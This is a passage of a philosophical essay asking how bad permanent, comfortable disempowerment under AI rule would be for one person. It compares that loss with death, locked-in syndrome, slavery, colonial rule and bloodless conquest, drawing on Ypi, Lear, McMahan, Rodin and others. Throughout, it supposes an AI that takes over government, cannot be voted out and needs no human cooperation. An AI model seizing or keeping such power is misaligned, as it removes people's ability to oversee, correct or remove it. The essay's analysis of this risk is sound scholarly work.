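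In Oregon's figures, 356 of the 400 patients were concerned about losing autonomy, and the same number were concerned about being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable. At least 312 must have had both concerns, so we can't tell how many would have chosen death because of lost autonomy alone. They also had little life left to give up, since the law requires a prognosis of six months or less. Even then, at least 100 of the 637 people who received a prescription that year never used it and died of natural causes. The autonomy that patients feared losing was presumably control over their bodies and daily care. The figures show that such control matters a great deal to people at the end of life, but not that anyone would give up forty healthy years for it, still less for a vote that counts.

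### Getting used to it

People who live with extreme restrictions tend to rate their lives more highly than others expect. The clearest case is locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, perhaps able to communicate only by blinking or moving her eyes. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* reports answers from 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them doctors or other clinicians. When they imagined themselves locked in, 56% did not want to be kept alive.

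*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked patients to rate their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before their illness. Of the 65 patients who gave usable answers, 72% gave a score of zero or more, and half of that group scored +3 or higher. The other 28% had a median score of −4. Only four of the 59 who answered the question on euthanasia wished for it. But only 21% spent most of their day on activities they considered important.

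These results probably overstate patients' well-being. Bruno and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a patients' association. Many did not reply, and those who left out the questions on well-being tended to be in more pain. Patients needed a carer's help to answer, which may have made them reluctant to complain. Those who had been locked in for longer were happier, which suggests that people adapt, but could also mean that unhappy patients die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a follow-up that gives slightly better evidence on adaptation, because the same 39 patients answered questions in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved, although the follow-up too could include only people who had survived.

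About half of the patients who said they were happy did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Perhaps they were content from day to day but did not think their lives were worth prolonging. A person can report a good mood and still judge that she has lost a great deal.

If most people can adapt to being unable to move, they can surely adapt to being unable to change their government, so the yearly score for comfortable disempowerment might soon rise back towards 0.8. But a locked-in patient in France, who has lost nearly all her power to do things, can still refuse treatment, and courts and voters can still act on her behalf if her carers abuse her. People under the AI have healthy bodies but no such protection. Adaptation could restore their happiness but not the protection, so it would weaken a complaint about welfare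 much more than one about domination.

### Slavery and social death

Slavery is the hardest test for the claim that losing power is always much less bad than dying. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slave-holding societies from antiquity to the Americas. He defined slavery as the permanent, violent domination of people who are dishonoured and "natally alienated", meaning that no one has to recognise their ties to their parents, children or ancestors. A master could sell a woman's son, and she had no standing as his mother to object. Patterson called this condition social death. He also argued that slavery typically began as a substitute for real death. The victor spared a captive's life on condition that he obeyed, and the captive then had no social existence except through his master.

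Most enslaved people chose to live, and went on to bring up children, practise their religions and look after one another. If social death had been as bad as death, we might expect most of them to have been indifferent to staying alive. But some chose death for themselves or their children. Captives threw themselves from slave ships so often that crews hung nets along the sides, and sailors force-fed those who refused to eat. In 1856, Margaret Garner, who had escaped from Kentucky to Ohio, killed her two-year-old daughter as slave catchers closed in, so that nobody could take the girl back.

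The choice to live is limited evidence of how much slavery took from people. Slaves often lacked the means to kill themselves, or believed that suicide was a sin, or had children who needed them. More importantly, choosing to live shows only that a life is better than nothing. If a year of freedom is worth 0.8 to a woman and a year in slavery 0.1, she has reason to go on living, although she has lost seven-eighths of what death would have taken from her when she was free. The risks that people took to escape may be more revealing. With the same values, it makes sense for her to run as long as the chance of dying in the attempt is below 87.5%. Someone who would accept a risk that high thinks slavery has already taken most of the value of her life, even if she would never kill herself.

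Historians have also questioned how far slavery amounted to social death. Vincent Brown objected in 2009 that scholars were treating Patterson's term as a description of what slaves experienced, even though their funerals, families and revolts show that they fought to keep a social life of their own. Patterson accepted that slaves had relationships, but stressed that no one else had to respect those relationships. This matters for disempowerment because much of what made slaves' lives worth living was what they managed to keep from their masters. An AI that watched everyone constantly could leave people far less room to do this than any plantation owner did.

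Comfortable disempowerment has little in common with social death. The bus driver is under the AI's power, but it does not beat her, her grandchildren are recognised as hers, and her neighbours still respect her. Her situation resembles slavery mainly in that she cannot leave or appeal to anyone else. Harsh disempowerment is much closer to social death and could include everything on Patterson's list.

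Permanent disempowerment would also be worse than slavery in one way, because nobody could realistically hope to escape it or hope that their children would be free. Frederick Douglass, describing the escape he and some friends planned in the 1830s, wrote that he would "prefer death to hopeless bondage". He had been a slave all his life and had stayed alive, but he had hopes of getting away. Many people who never escaped could hope that their children would be free, and some of those children eventually were. If hope was a large part of what kept enslaved people going, then their choice to live is weaker evidence that a harsh life without hope would be worth living.

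## What do conquest and colonial rule show about the harm of losing self-rule?

Colonial rule is closer than slavery to the retired bus driver's situation. Slavery put individual people in the power of individual masters, whereas colonial rule took control of a whole society's common affairs while often leaving people in their own homes, with their own families and work. Hundreds of millions of people have lived under colonial rule, so there is some historical evidence of how losing self-rule affected them.

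Colonisers also killed, robbed and enslaved people, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing self-rule. Bufacchi (2017) criticises philosophers for overlooking this extreme violence when they debate why colonialism was wrong. He thinks the injustice lay in the colonisers' arbitrary power, which they used violence to entrench. But comfortable disempowerment involves no violence, so we need to know what colonised people could have complained about if their rulers had governed well.

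### Would well-run colonial rule still have wronged anyone?

The political theorist Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that even benign colonial rule is wrong, because colonisers create a political association with the people they rule and deny them equal and reciprocal terms in it. They can do this in how they set up the association, in the rules it then follows, or in both. Her argument doesn't depend on nationality or rights to land.

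One of her examples is the Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Maori chiefs signed in New Zealand in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Queen all the rights and powers of sovereignty. In the Maori text, they gave her only "the government over their land" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. The chiefs could reasonably have thought they were handing over some administration and keeping the final say. Voters would be in a similar position if they let an AI run their city, expecting to keep the final say, and then found that nobody could take the work back.

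Ypi compares colonial rule to a forced marriage to explain why good government would not make it right. In her example, a woman's parents force her to marry a drunk who rules the household harshly. They later regret it, end the marriage and force her to marry a richer, more handsome and more sophisticated man. The second husband is better, but she still had no say in whom she married.

This gives each colonised person a complaint that good treatment doesn't remove. It doesn't show how strong the complaint is, and Ypi says she is not trying to measure that. The comparison with marriage may also make the complaint seem stronger than it is, because a husband shares a woman's bed, money and home, whereas a colonial governor might affect her mainly through the tax on salt.

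In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini doubts that Ypi has identified a wrong. She imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada and governs it justly. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services, and can vote in the new union. They are better off than the bus driver because their votes still count. Still, most people would feel Sweden had done something wrong.

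Individual Canadians' lack of consent doesn't seem to explain why taking over Canada would be wrong, since most Swedes never consented to the Swedish government either, and a police officer doesn't need an attacker's consent to stop him. The wrong might instead lie in Canada's lack of consent as a collective agent, but then it would also be wrong to take over a tyranny without the tyranny's consent, even if its subjects were delighted. Valentini rejects this because she thinks, as a contractualist would, that a group's will matters only if it serves the legitimate interests of individuals.

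She leaves two possibilities open. One is that the takeover isn't wrong in itself. Real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so we have good reason to oppose all of them, and our intuitions may not adjust to a hypothetical one without violence. If so, some of the horror people feel at comfortable disempowerment may also come from imagining something much harsher.

The other possibility is that the takeover damages interests that each Canadian has. Valentini mentions Stilz's view that people want to be makers of their institutions, and adds an interest in not being disrespected. Every society has accepted rules about who decides what, and breaking them is disrespectful, as jumping a queue is in Britain. Sweden disrespects each Canadian by ignoring the procedures Canadians use to make their decisions.

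A single person can make this complaint, but the complaint might not last. After fifty years of AI rule, the accepted rules might give the AI the authority to decide, and it would then disrespect nobody by deciding. Only people who remembered the old rules would have been wronged in this way.

Valentini also thinks that either complaint requires a society that was reasonably just before the takeover. She says that many colonised societies probably weren't reasonably just, and neither were their colonisers, so she concludes that colonialism had no procedural wrong of its own. AI rule over a well-run democracy would be closer to her imaginary case than most real conquests were, so a Canadian would have the full complaint, though someone living under a dictator might not have it at all.

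Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, defends the more common view that even benign colonial rule would be wrong. He thinks the test is whether people are ruled against their will, not whether they ever consented. Few French citizens ever consented to the French state, but most support it, whereas most Algerians rejected French rule. He considers this test too broad as an account of colonialism, because it also covers Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. He adds that colonial rule undermines a community's capacity to shape its own future.

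Renzo traces all this to an interest that individuals have in deciding things with people they have a valuable relationship with. Suppose he and his wife disagree about how to bring up their children, and an outsider forces them to do it Renzo's way. The outsider has still wronged him, because he wanted to make the decision with his wife. A colonised person who was committed to deciding things with her fellow citizens could make the same complaint, even if the governor did exactly what she would have voted for.

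Of these accounts, Renzo's gives the bus driver the clearest complaint under a well-run AI, because it doesn't depend on bad results or on the current rules. But it too is persuasive partly because it draws on family life. A father has half the say in how to bring up his children, and few things matter more to him, whereas a voter is one among millions and often votes on things she rarely thinks about.

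### When nobody in particular is to blame

Catherine Lu's *Reconciliation as Non-Alienation* (2023) focuses less on single acts of conquest than on the social structures that conquest left behind. Laws, racial ideas and institutions can keep harming people even when nobody intends it any longer. *Shame, Justice, and Decolonization* (2018), a reply to her earlier work, describes this focus on structures as a move away from particular harms done by particular agents.

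Lu thinks such structures can alienate people. Alienation happens to individuals, so her account may fit a view on which only individuals have complaints, even though it looks like a poor fit. Lu takes the idea from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who treats alienation as a kind of lost freedom. Alienated people, who in Lu's phrase are not "at home in the world", cannot see what they do as their own or recognise themselves in the lives they lead.

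A well-run colony could alienate people in this sense if it gave them rights and services but no say in the terms on which they lived. Lu cites Glen Coulthard's argument that colonised people do not become self-determining merely because the state recognises them. The bus driver might likewise feel that she was not self-determining under an AI that granted her every right she asked for. But if she still recognised herself in her work, her friendships and her family, she would be much less alienated than many colonised people were.

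Lu also points out that independence often gave power to a new state and not to all the peoples inside it. Indigenous peoples in particular could end up under a government they had never accepted, with no standing of their own in international law. An AI takeover would replace one ruler they had not chosen with another, so they would lose less than citizens whose country had treated them as its own. But they would also lose the chance to change their position.

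The treatment of Indigenous children in Canada shows why that chance matters. For more than a century, the residential school system separated children from their families to assimilate them. The officials who ran the system called it education, and parents had no power to stop it. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 of the children died. Its chair, Murray Sinclair, later thought the number might be as high as 15,000 to 25,000. The top of that range would be one child in six.

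This is a powerful reason to fear losing self-rule, whatever the new rulers promise. But it concerns harms that can follow a loss of control, which comfortable disempowerment excludes by definition. It is better evidence about the danger of ending up in the harsh case than about the comfortable case.

### What the Crow lost

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, who survived as a people but could no longer live by their own idea of a good life. They had hunted buffalo in what is now Montana, but near the end of the nineteenth century, with the buffalo gone, they gave up hunting under pressure and moved onto a reservation. A review in The New York Review of Books stresses that Lear's subject is not genocide, because many of the Crow lived through the change.

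The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story in the late 1920s. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened." This was not literally true, since by then he had spent decades on the reservation, had farmed, and had gone to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear says in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he first heard the words at a lecture in the late 1980s and that they really upset him.

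Lear's explanation depends on how the Crow judged a life. A man won the highest honour by "counting coups", acts of bravery against an enemy. According to Normale News, a warrior might plant a special stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that line or die. On the reservation, after war between the tribes ended, nobody could count coups any more. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but doing so would not be brave, nor would running away from it be cowardly.

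Much else in Crow life had mattered because it supported hunting and war. Cooking a meal, for instance, had helped prepare someone to hunt or fight. On Lear's reading, the Crow could no longer succeed or fail by their old standards, because nothing they could do fell under those standards, and so nothing that happened counted as an event in the kind of life they understood. Lear presents this only as something Plenty Coups might have meant.

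A warrior of thirty could make a very serious complaint about this. He might have had forty years left, and he lost the whole way of living in which he could succeed or fail, whereas the trade unionist whose cause AI rule would defeat can at least say that she tried and failed. On Dorsey's view, which judges a harm by its effect on a person's main projects, the warrior's loss would be of the same kind as death.

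But losing self-rule caused only part of this harm. An independent Crow nation would also have been in trouble without buffalo. And a benevolent ruler would presumably have stopped the tribes from killing one another, which would also have ended the counting of coups. The example therefore shows how much people can lose when their way of life ends, but not how much they lose from being ruled by others alone.

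Something similar could happen under AI to people who measure their lives by being needed. A surgeon might still operate on plastic models as a hobby, but she would no longer be saving anyone. Like the cancer researcher, though, she could lose this even if voters could still switch the AI off. Permanent disempowerment by itself would make a smaller set of ideals meaningless, such as being a good legislator or a fearless campaigner. The bus driver could still be a good neighbour and grandmother, and know what it would mean to fail at either.

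Plenty Coups did not give up. In 1857, when he was nine, he dreamed that the buffalo would disappear, and the dream helped him believe that the Crow could find a new way to live well, though he couldn't yet say what it would be. Lear calls this radical hope. People under AI rule might also find new ways to live, but they would lack the power to bargain over the terms, which Plenty Coups used for much of his life.

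### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

The most striking figures on self-rule and well-being come from Canada. *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, by Chandler and Lalonde, describes two studies of suicide in the nearly 200 First Nations communities of British Columbia. Their first study, published in 1998, covered 1987 to 1992. Among Indigenous people aged 15 to 24, the annual suicide rate was 108.4 per 100,000, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province.

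Despite that average, more than half of the communities had no youth suicides, while a few had extremely high rates. Chandler and Lalonde suspected that youth suicide was less common in communities that had kept a connection with their past and some control over their future. They checked government records for six signs of this and, for each sign, compared suicide rates in communities with and without it.

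| Sign | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils at community-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early action to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural activities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Communities with none of the six had a rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government made by far the largest difference, but only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people in the study lived in self-governing communities, so their rate of 18.2 amounts to about two deaths over the whole period. At the rate found in the other communities, there would have been about thirteen. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but three more deaths would have raised the rate to about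 45.

The second study covered 1993 to 2000 and found the same unevenness. About 90% of youth suicides occurred in 12% of the communities, and mostly the same communities as before had either very high rates or none. Poverty did not explain the pattern. Chandler and Lalonde combined six indicators of community poverty and found a correlation with suicide of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. They report that the signs of cultural continuity, by contrast, were strongly related to suicide rates.

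This doesn't prove that self-government prevents suicide. *The RISC research project*, a study of injuries in the same province, calls the findings important but "not causal". The self-governing communities had negotiated most successfully with the Canadian authorities. A community with trusted leaders and fewer family tragedies might well negotiate better and lose fewer young people to suicide. Chandler and Lalonde admit that some third factor could explain both.

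The six signs may also measure more than the survival of a culture. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* suggests that they may partly reflect local self-determination, which would make the figures more relevant to disempowerment. But self-determination and cultural survival are hard to separate, since a community that runs its own school can decide to teach its own language there.

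Even if self-government explained the whole difference, which is a generous assumption, it would account for about 103 deaths per 100,000 young people a year, or a risk of roughly 1% over the ten years from 15 to 24. That would be a catastrophe for a small community, and many more people would be grieving or in despair. For one young person, though, that risk is a far smaller harm than being killed. Many of these young people also had relatives who had been through the residential schools, so they did not start from comfort.

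The study also concerns local control of things like schools and clinics, which a benevolent AI could leave to the people who use them. If such control protects young people, they might keep much of that protection under comfortable disempowerment, although the AI could take the control away at any time.

### Places that chose to stay dependent

Some places have turned down the chance of more self-rule, which nobody would do if living under a distant government were nearly as bad as death. An often cited example is Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of three South Pacific atolls with about 1,500 inhabitants. It held two votes on becoming self-governing in free association with New Zealand, each requiring a two-thirds majority.

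In February 2006, 349 of the 581 valid votes (60%) were in favour. In October 2007, 446 of 692 (64%) were in favour, 16 votes too few. Tokelau remained dependent both times, but most of its voters had wanted the change, so it is a weaker example than it first appears.

About three-quarters of voters in Bermuda rejected independence from Britain in 1995, and nearly four-fifths of voters in Martinique rejected greater autonomy from France in 2010. Ypi thinks that Martinique and its neighbour Guadeloupe no longer suffer a colonial injustice, because their residents are full French citizens and send representatives to the French parliament.

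Voters may have had many reasons, including subsidies, passports and distrust of local politicians, but they evidently did not think a state of their own was worth every sacrifice. This counts against the idea that the bus driver has a grave complaint simply because someone far away who is more competent than her neighbours looks after defence and the currency.

But none of these voters chose to have no say. Tokelau already ran most of its local affairs, and all three places could vote on the question again. People from Tokelau and Martinique could also move to New Zealand or mainland France, where they would have the same rights as other citizens. Valentini makes a related point about Scotland's 2014 vote on leaving the United Kingdom. She allows that Britain might have wronged the Scots if it had refused them the vote. They had a reason to want the choice, even though a majority voted to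 stay.

The bus driver would lose that choice. If she would have voted for the AI anyway, she would lose less than someone who would have voted against it, but she couldn't vote it out ten years later if she changed her mind.

### How rule by AI would differ

Colonisers were human beings who claimed to be better than the human beings they ruled. They said that Africans and Indians were like children and could not govern themselves, and they built the claim into their laws, their railway carriages and their clubs. An AI without moral status would not rank above anybody, and if it said that it could run a health service better than people can, it might be telling the truth. This makes the complaint against AI weaker, because much of the insult disappears. (Some of it returns if the people who built the AI decided that everyone else's opinion didn't matter.)

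However, the colonisers' claim to superiority was false, and that helped people to end their rule. Colonised people learned the rulers' languages, laws and military methods, and used these to win independence. Rule by an AI that really was far more capable would be less insulting but harder to escape, because people could not expect to catch up with it in the same way.

Colonial governments also needed the people they governed. In the early twentieth century, Britain ruled some 300 million Indians with about a thousand senior civil servants and relied on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers for nearly everything else. Gandhi's campaigns worked by withdrawing that cooperation. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, an AI-run state would not need its people in this way. This strengthens the complaint about domination, because the AI would face less of a check than a viceroy did.

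Colonised people could appeal to voters in London or Paris, to rival powers and, after 1945, to the United Nations, which declared in 1960 that all peoples had a right to complete freedom. If AI governed everywhere, no outsiders would be left to shame or pressure it.

The killing in conquests can make the loss of self-rule itself seem worse than it was. When we think of the Spanish in Mexico or the Belgians in the Congo, we think first of the dead, and it is very difficult to judge the loss of self-rule separately. The absence of killing is enough to make the complaint against a bloodless AI takeover weaker than a typical complaint against conquest. Conquest also often destroyed religions, languages and families, which comfortable disempowerment would leave intact. Harsh disempowerment, however, could fairly be compared with the worst colonies.

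Colonial rule could end, and in most places it did. Ypi thinks that even a colonial injustice can be superseded if the descendants of those who suffered it come to have a genuine say. Permanent AI rule could never be put right in this way. This clearly makes it worse for humanity, but how much worse it is for one person is less clear. An Algerian who lived from 1850 to 1910 spent his entire life under French rule, and the French departure in 1962 made no difference to his taxes or how officials treated him.

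He could still hope that the colonizers would leave, and he could raise his children to work for independence. Losing that hope would have been a heavy blow to a man who lived for the cause. For most people, it would probably have been a smaller loss than what colonial rule did to them while they were alive. The worst of that came from violence, poverty and contempt, which the bus driver does not face.

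## May people kill to stop a conquest that would itself kill no one?

Real colonial rule involved so much violence that it is hard to judge the loss of self-rule separately. Philosophers of war have long argued about a case that makes this easier, in which invaders would hurt nobody unless somebody resisted. Most people think a country may fight such invaders, even though this means killing them. In ordinary life, people may kill only to prevent something very grave, such as murder, rape or enslavement. If both beliefs are right, losing self-government seems comparably grave, and the retired bus driver's complaint is far more serious than it has looked so far.

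The dispute is about proportionality, the requirement that the harm people do in defence not be excessive compared with the harm they prevent. A woman may kill a man who is trying to murder her. Most people think a farmer may not shoot thieves who are running off with his apples, although a German court acquitted one in 1920 who had done so. The harm of a bloodless conquest must lie somewhere between murder and the theft of apples.

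### Invaders who would rather not fight

In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan calls this kind of conquest "lesser aggression". The aggressor wants territory, resources or political control and uses violence only as a means to get them, so its victims can avoid all the bloodshed by giving in.

One of his examples is John Steinbeck's novella *The Moon Is Down* (1942), about an occupied mining town. The colonel in charge tells the mayor that he wants the coal and the fishing, and that it is more an engineering job than a conquest. When an officer orders a miner to do his usual work, the miner swings his pick at him and kills another officer who steps between them. The occupiers execute the miner. Later his widow stabs a lonely young soldier who has come to her hoping for kindness. Steinbeck wrote the book as wartime propaganda and evidently expected readers to side with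 the miner and his widow.

This debate can help with comfortable disempowerment, which is much like lesser aggression that has permanently succeeded, but not with harsh disempowerment. McMahan says that invaders who would indefinitely impose martial law, curfews and tight limits on emigration are not lesser aggressors, because people may kill to escape long captivity.

### Can a country die?

The traditional defence of fighting compares states with persons, which Michael Walzer calls the domestic analogy. On a common version, losing sovereignty is to a state what death is to a person, and losing territory is like losing a limb. The aggressor's dead soldiers then count only as its wounds. If a country kills ten thousand of them to stay independent, it has only injured another state to save its own life, which sounds clearly proportionate.

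McMahan rejects this because defenders who act against a state also kill people, and they need to justify those killings. The analogy would also allow too much, because a state can survive the deaths of many civilians, so defenders could kill them as well. Even its supporters apply it differently, since Walzer seems to match territory with life and sovereignty with liberty.

The analogy between a state's death and a person's is little help to anyone who thinks that only individuals have complaints. McMahan points out that Poland and the Poles survived partition, mass murder and decades of rule from Moscow. The Poles whom the occupiers didn't murder lost a great deal, but their state's death was not a kind of death for them.

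The Falklands War shows the problem with counting only the state's survival. Argentina seized the islands from Britain in 1982, when they had about 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thinks Argentine rule would probably have changed their daily lives rather little. The war to recover the islands killed about 650 Argentines and wounded 1,100, almost as many casualties as there were islanders. McMahan thinks this might have been proportionate, but that killing 100,000 Argentines for the same purpose would not have been.

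### Are political interests vital?

In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, Rodin concludes that states have no right to defend their independence by war. His earlier book, *War and Self-Defense* (2002), used a "bloodless invasion" argument, in which an army will take over a country without killing anyone as long as nobody resists. Law and tradition let the country fight. But if national defence is just many people defending their lives together, they have no lives to defend against this invasion. The right to fight must rest on something else, and Rodin thinks nothing else is strong enough.

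Rodin tests the value of a shared way of life by considering a corporate takeover. In 2010 the American food company Kraft took over Cadbury, a British chocolate maker with Quaker roots that had built a model village for its workers and inspired great loyalty. Cadbury's chairman, chief executive and finance chief left within a day, and a historic factory closed. Nobody suggested that the staff should take up arms. Yet people spend about a third of their waking adult lives at work and often make their closest friends there, while they deal with state officials only occasionally. Rodin doubts that a state's independence can be worth so many lives if Cadbury's independence was not worth any.

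The Cadbury example works well against the idea that people may kill to preserve a group identity. It is weaker against Pettit's complaint about unchecked power, because a Cadbury worker could resign, and Kraft could not tax or imprison her.

Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, sets out the bloodless-invasion argument more exactly. His target is reductionism, the view that the morality of killing in war is just the ordinary morality of killing. His premises, in plainer words, are:

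1. According to reductionism, people may kill in war only when ordinary morality between individuals allows it.
2. Ordinary morality allows deliberate killing in self-defence, and killing as an unintended side effect when this is the lesser evil.
3. Even on the most permissive plausible view, a defender may deliberately kill someone only to protect a vital interest, unless that person is culpable for the threat.
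4. The same condition applies to killing someone as a side effect.
5. Nobody can repel an invasion without killing many people who are not culpable, some deliberately and some as a side effect.
6. Some invaders threaten only "purely political interests", meaning people's interest in their own state's control of a territory.
7. Purely political interests are not vital interests.
8. An acceptable theory of war must allow people to fight such invaders.

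Premises 2 to 7 imply that ordinary morality forbids the killing that a war against these invaders would require. Reductionism must therefore forbid the war, so by premise 8 reductionism is unacceptable.

The seventh premise matters most here. Lazar's vital interests include not being killed, seriously wounded, tortured, raped or kidnapped. If Scotland voted to leave the United Kingdom, he argues, the English would lose their state's control of Scotland, but this would be nothing like being kidnapped. People in a conquered territory may also lose their vote, which is worse. Lazar therefore imagines a woman who has an accident outside a man's house and innocently blocks his way to the polling station. He thinks the man may not harm her to clear the road, even if the same thing happened at every election.

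His voter loses less than the bus driver, because he still lives in a democracy, where his neighbours vote and the courts can protect him. Nobody in comfortable disempowerment has that protection. Still, the case suggests that a lifetime without a vote is not by itself grave enough to justify killing an innocent person.

Lazar doesn't conclude that countries must surrender. He accepts premise 8 and gives up reductionism, whereas Rodin rejects premise 8. Both think these political interests are not vital, though they disagree about war. Lazar suspects that the full case for fighting depends on collective or impersonal goods. If so, we could infer little from a right to resist a bloodless conquest about how much each person stands to lose from it.

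### Raising the value of self-government

Someone could reject the seventh premise and say that losing self-government damages each person's well-being badly enough to justify lethal force. National defence would then rest on individuals' complaints after all. The permanence of the loss makes this reply more plausible. A victim may kill to prevent a kidnapping that would last only a week, so it is not absurd to think that people may kill to prevent a lifelong loss of political control. But the bus driver still decides when she eats, sleeps and goes outside, which a kidnapping victim cannot do.

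Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that disempowerment is as bad as death. People may kill to prevent a kidnapping, although most would much rather be kidnapped than killed. Lethal force can be proportionate to harms well short of death, so even if people may kill to prevent disempowerment, it remains largely open how bad disempowerment is compared with death.

In *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*, Steinhoff thinks Rodin underestimates what a victim loses by giving in. Unlike a pickpocket who takes a dollar, a mugger who demands it at gunpoint also takes control of his victim's body for a while, which Steinhoff calls a temporary enslavement. The mugger also humiliates her and attacks the legal order that protects everyone. Steinhoff adds that the police don't have to hand over a citizen's coin collection to armed robbers, even if the robbers promise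 to hurt nobody who cooperates. The officers may stand their ground and shoot if they have to defend their own lives.

This shows that people who give in can lose more than the thing they hand over. But both examples are persuasive largely because someone is threatened with a gun. Lazar points out that an invader could take over the important institutions and use force only to defend itself. An AI could come to power in much the same way, without threatening the bus driver. She would lose her independence without the experience of obeying a man with a gun.

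Emerton and Handfield (2014), in *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege*, ask why a country may fight what they call a mere change of government, in which the invader replaces people's rulers but leaves them in their homes. They think a country may fight only if it is justified in endangering its own members and its political organisation is valuable enough to defend by force.

Emerton and Handfield argue that if one liberal state invaded another and set up equally good institutions, liberals who value states only for protecting individual rights could not easily explain why anyone should fight. They find this implication implausible. They instead defend "prosaic statism", the view that existing institutions shape what people need and how they get it. The freedom to choose an occupation, for instance, matters more in an industrial economy than among subsistence farmers. Replacing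 a government can therefore do great damage even if the new one seems just as good in the abstract.

This gives people a good reason to distrust outsiders who promise to run their country better, but less reason to object to an AI that understood their institutions, kept them going and improved people's lives. Emerton and Handfield judge a state's value by its actual effects, and in comfortable disempowerment many of the effects are, by stipulation, good.

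### Fighting for other reasons

McMahan thinks that fighting lesser aggression is only sometimes permissible. Several of his reasons for allowing it have little to do with the value of self-government. Invaders who threaten to kill anyone who resists are more culpable than a thief who grabs a purse and runs. They may also want more than they admit, or come to want more later. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 with very little fighting, and invaded the rest of the country eight years later. If nobody ever resisted, there would be more invasions, although McMahan concedes that claims about deterrence are usually speculative.

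Lazar thinks people are probably justified in killing invaders who promise to kill anyone who resists, but that the case is different if the invaders will use force only to defend themselves. Suppose a man is insulting a woman and would fight for his life if she tried to kill him. She can't justify killing him by pointing out that he would fight back. Rodin goes further and treats even an explicit threat as a reason not to resist, since resistance will get people killed. He imagines an armed man who moves into a family's house, eats their food and makes them do all the work, but will hurt nobody who obeys. The parents could drive him out, but one of their children would probably die. Rodin expects most people to think the parents should put up with him.

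If people are justified in fighting a war because it would save lives or discourage future invasions, that doesn't show that self-government is worth a life. McMahan says his main considerations are largely independent of rights to sovereignty.

McMahan's discussion of harms spread over many victims is more relevant. Each soldier in a large invading army adds very little to what any one inhabitant loses, so it is unclear how a soldier could be liable to be killed, meaning that he has forfeited his right not to be killed through his own conduct. McMahan considers a case from Derek Parfit in which a thousand torturers each inflict a thousandth of the pain of torture on each of a thousand victims. He thinks the victims may kill all thousand torturers if nothing less will stop the pain. But he thinks that if someone acting alone gives a thousand people one barely noticeable pain each, they may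 not kill him, however large the total.

The difference is how badly each victim ends up. On this view, a soldier can be liable to be killed for his tiny part in a conquest only if the conquest does serious enough harm to individual people. McMahan thinks some lesser aggressors may be liable, and infers that harm considerably less bad than torture may be serious enough. He therefore lowers the standard for killing rather than arguing that political losses are almost as bad as death.

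McMahan thinks killing some soldiers may be permissible even when they are not liable to be killed. Let *d* be the harm of being killed and *x* the most harm a soldier is liable to suffer. The difference, *y* = *d* − *x*, is harm he is not liable to suffer. If the defenders must kill *n* soldiers, they have to justify *n* × *y* as a lesser evil than the harm of the conquest.

Some invented figures for the Falklands show how little this may require. Suppose that *d* is 100, *x* is 70, and each of the 1,800 islanders would lose 20 under Argentine rule.

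| Soldiers killed | Harm to justify as the lesser evil | Harm to islanders prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 650 × 30 = 19,500 | 1,800 × 20 = 36,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 × 30 = 3,000,000 | 1,800 × 20 = 36,000 |

On these figures, the British may kill 650 soldiers but not 100,000. This matches McMahan's verdict, even though each islander's loss is assumed to be only a fifth as bad as death. If the army were larger, each soldier would contribute less to the harm, so *x* would fall and the killing would be even harder to justify. The calculation adds up the losses of different islanders, which a strict contractualist would not allow. But someone who accepts the calculation can approve of the war without thinking that self-government is worth nearly as much to anyone as life.

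### Attackers and bystanders

More generally, permission to kill an attacker proves little because his own wrongdoing can make his interests count for less. People may therefore do more harm to him than he would have done to them. Lazar thinks how much less his interests count should depend on how culpable he is. Many invading soldiers are not very culpable. McMahan notes that they tend to be young, that their governments have often deceived them, and that they face punishment if they refuse to fight.

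If the attacker is an AI with no moral status, defenders may not have to weigh any harm to it. People may smash a machine to save a bicycle, so a right to destroy such an AI would be almost no evidence of how bad its rule was. These arguments do not justify violence against the people who build or run it, because defensive force must be necessary as well as proportionate, and it is not necessary while people can still use laws, courts and elections.

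McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who may be liable to some harm because of what they have done, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to everyone else. Steinhoff accuses Rodin of confusing the two. If a woman fires a shotgun at a mugger and also kills twelve passers-by, she has acted disproportionately, but this doesn't show that shooting only the mugger would have been wrong.

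Steinhoff is right about this, but the passers-by are a better guide to how serious the loss of self-government is, because they have done nothing to weaken their claim to life. Lazar thinks an innocent person's death can be an acceptable side effect only of protecting the vital interests of a greater number of people. One person therefore can't normally justify such a death even by saving her own life, so the fact that she can't justify it by keeping her vote doesn't show that her vote matters less to her than her life does.

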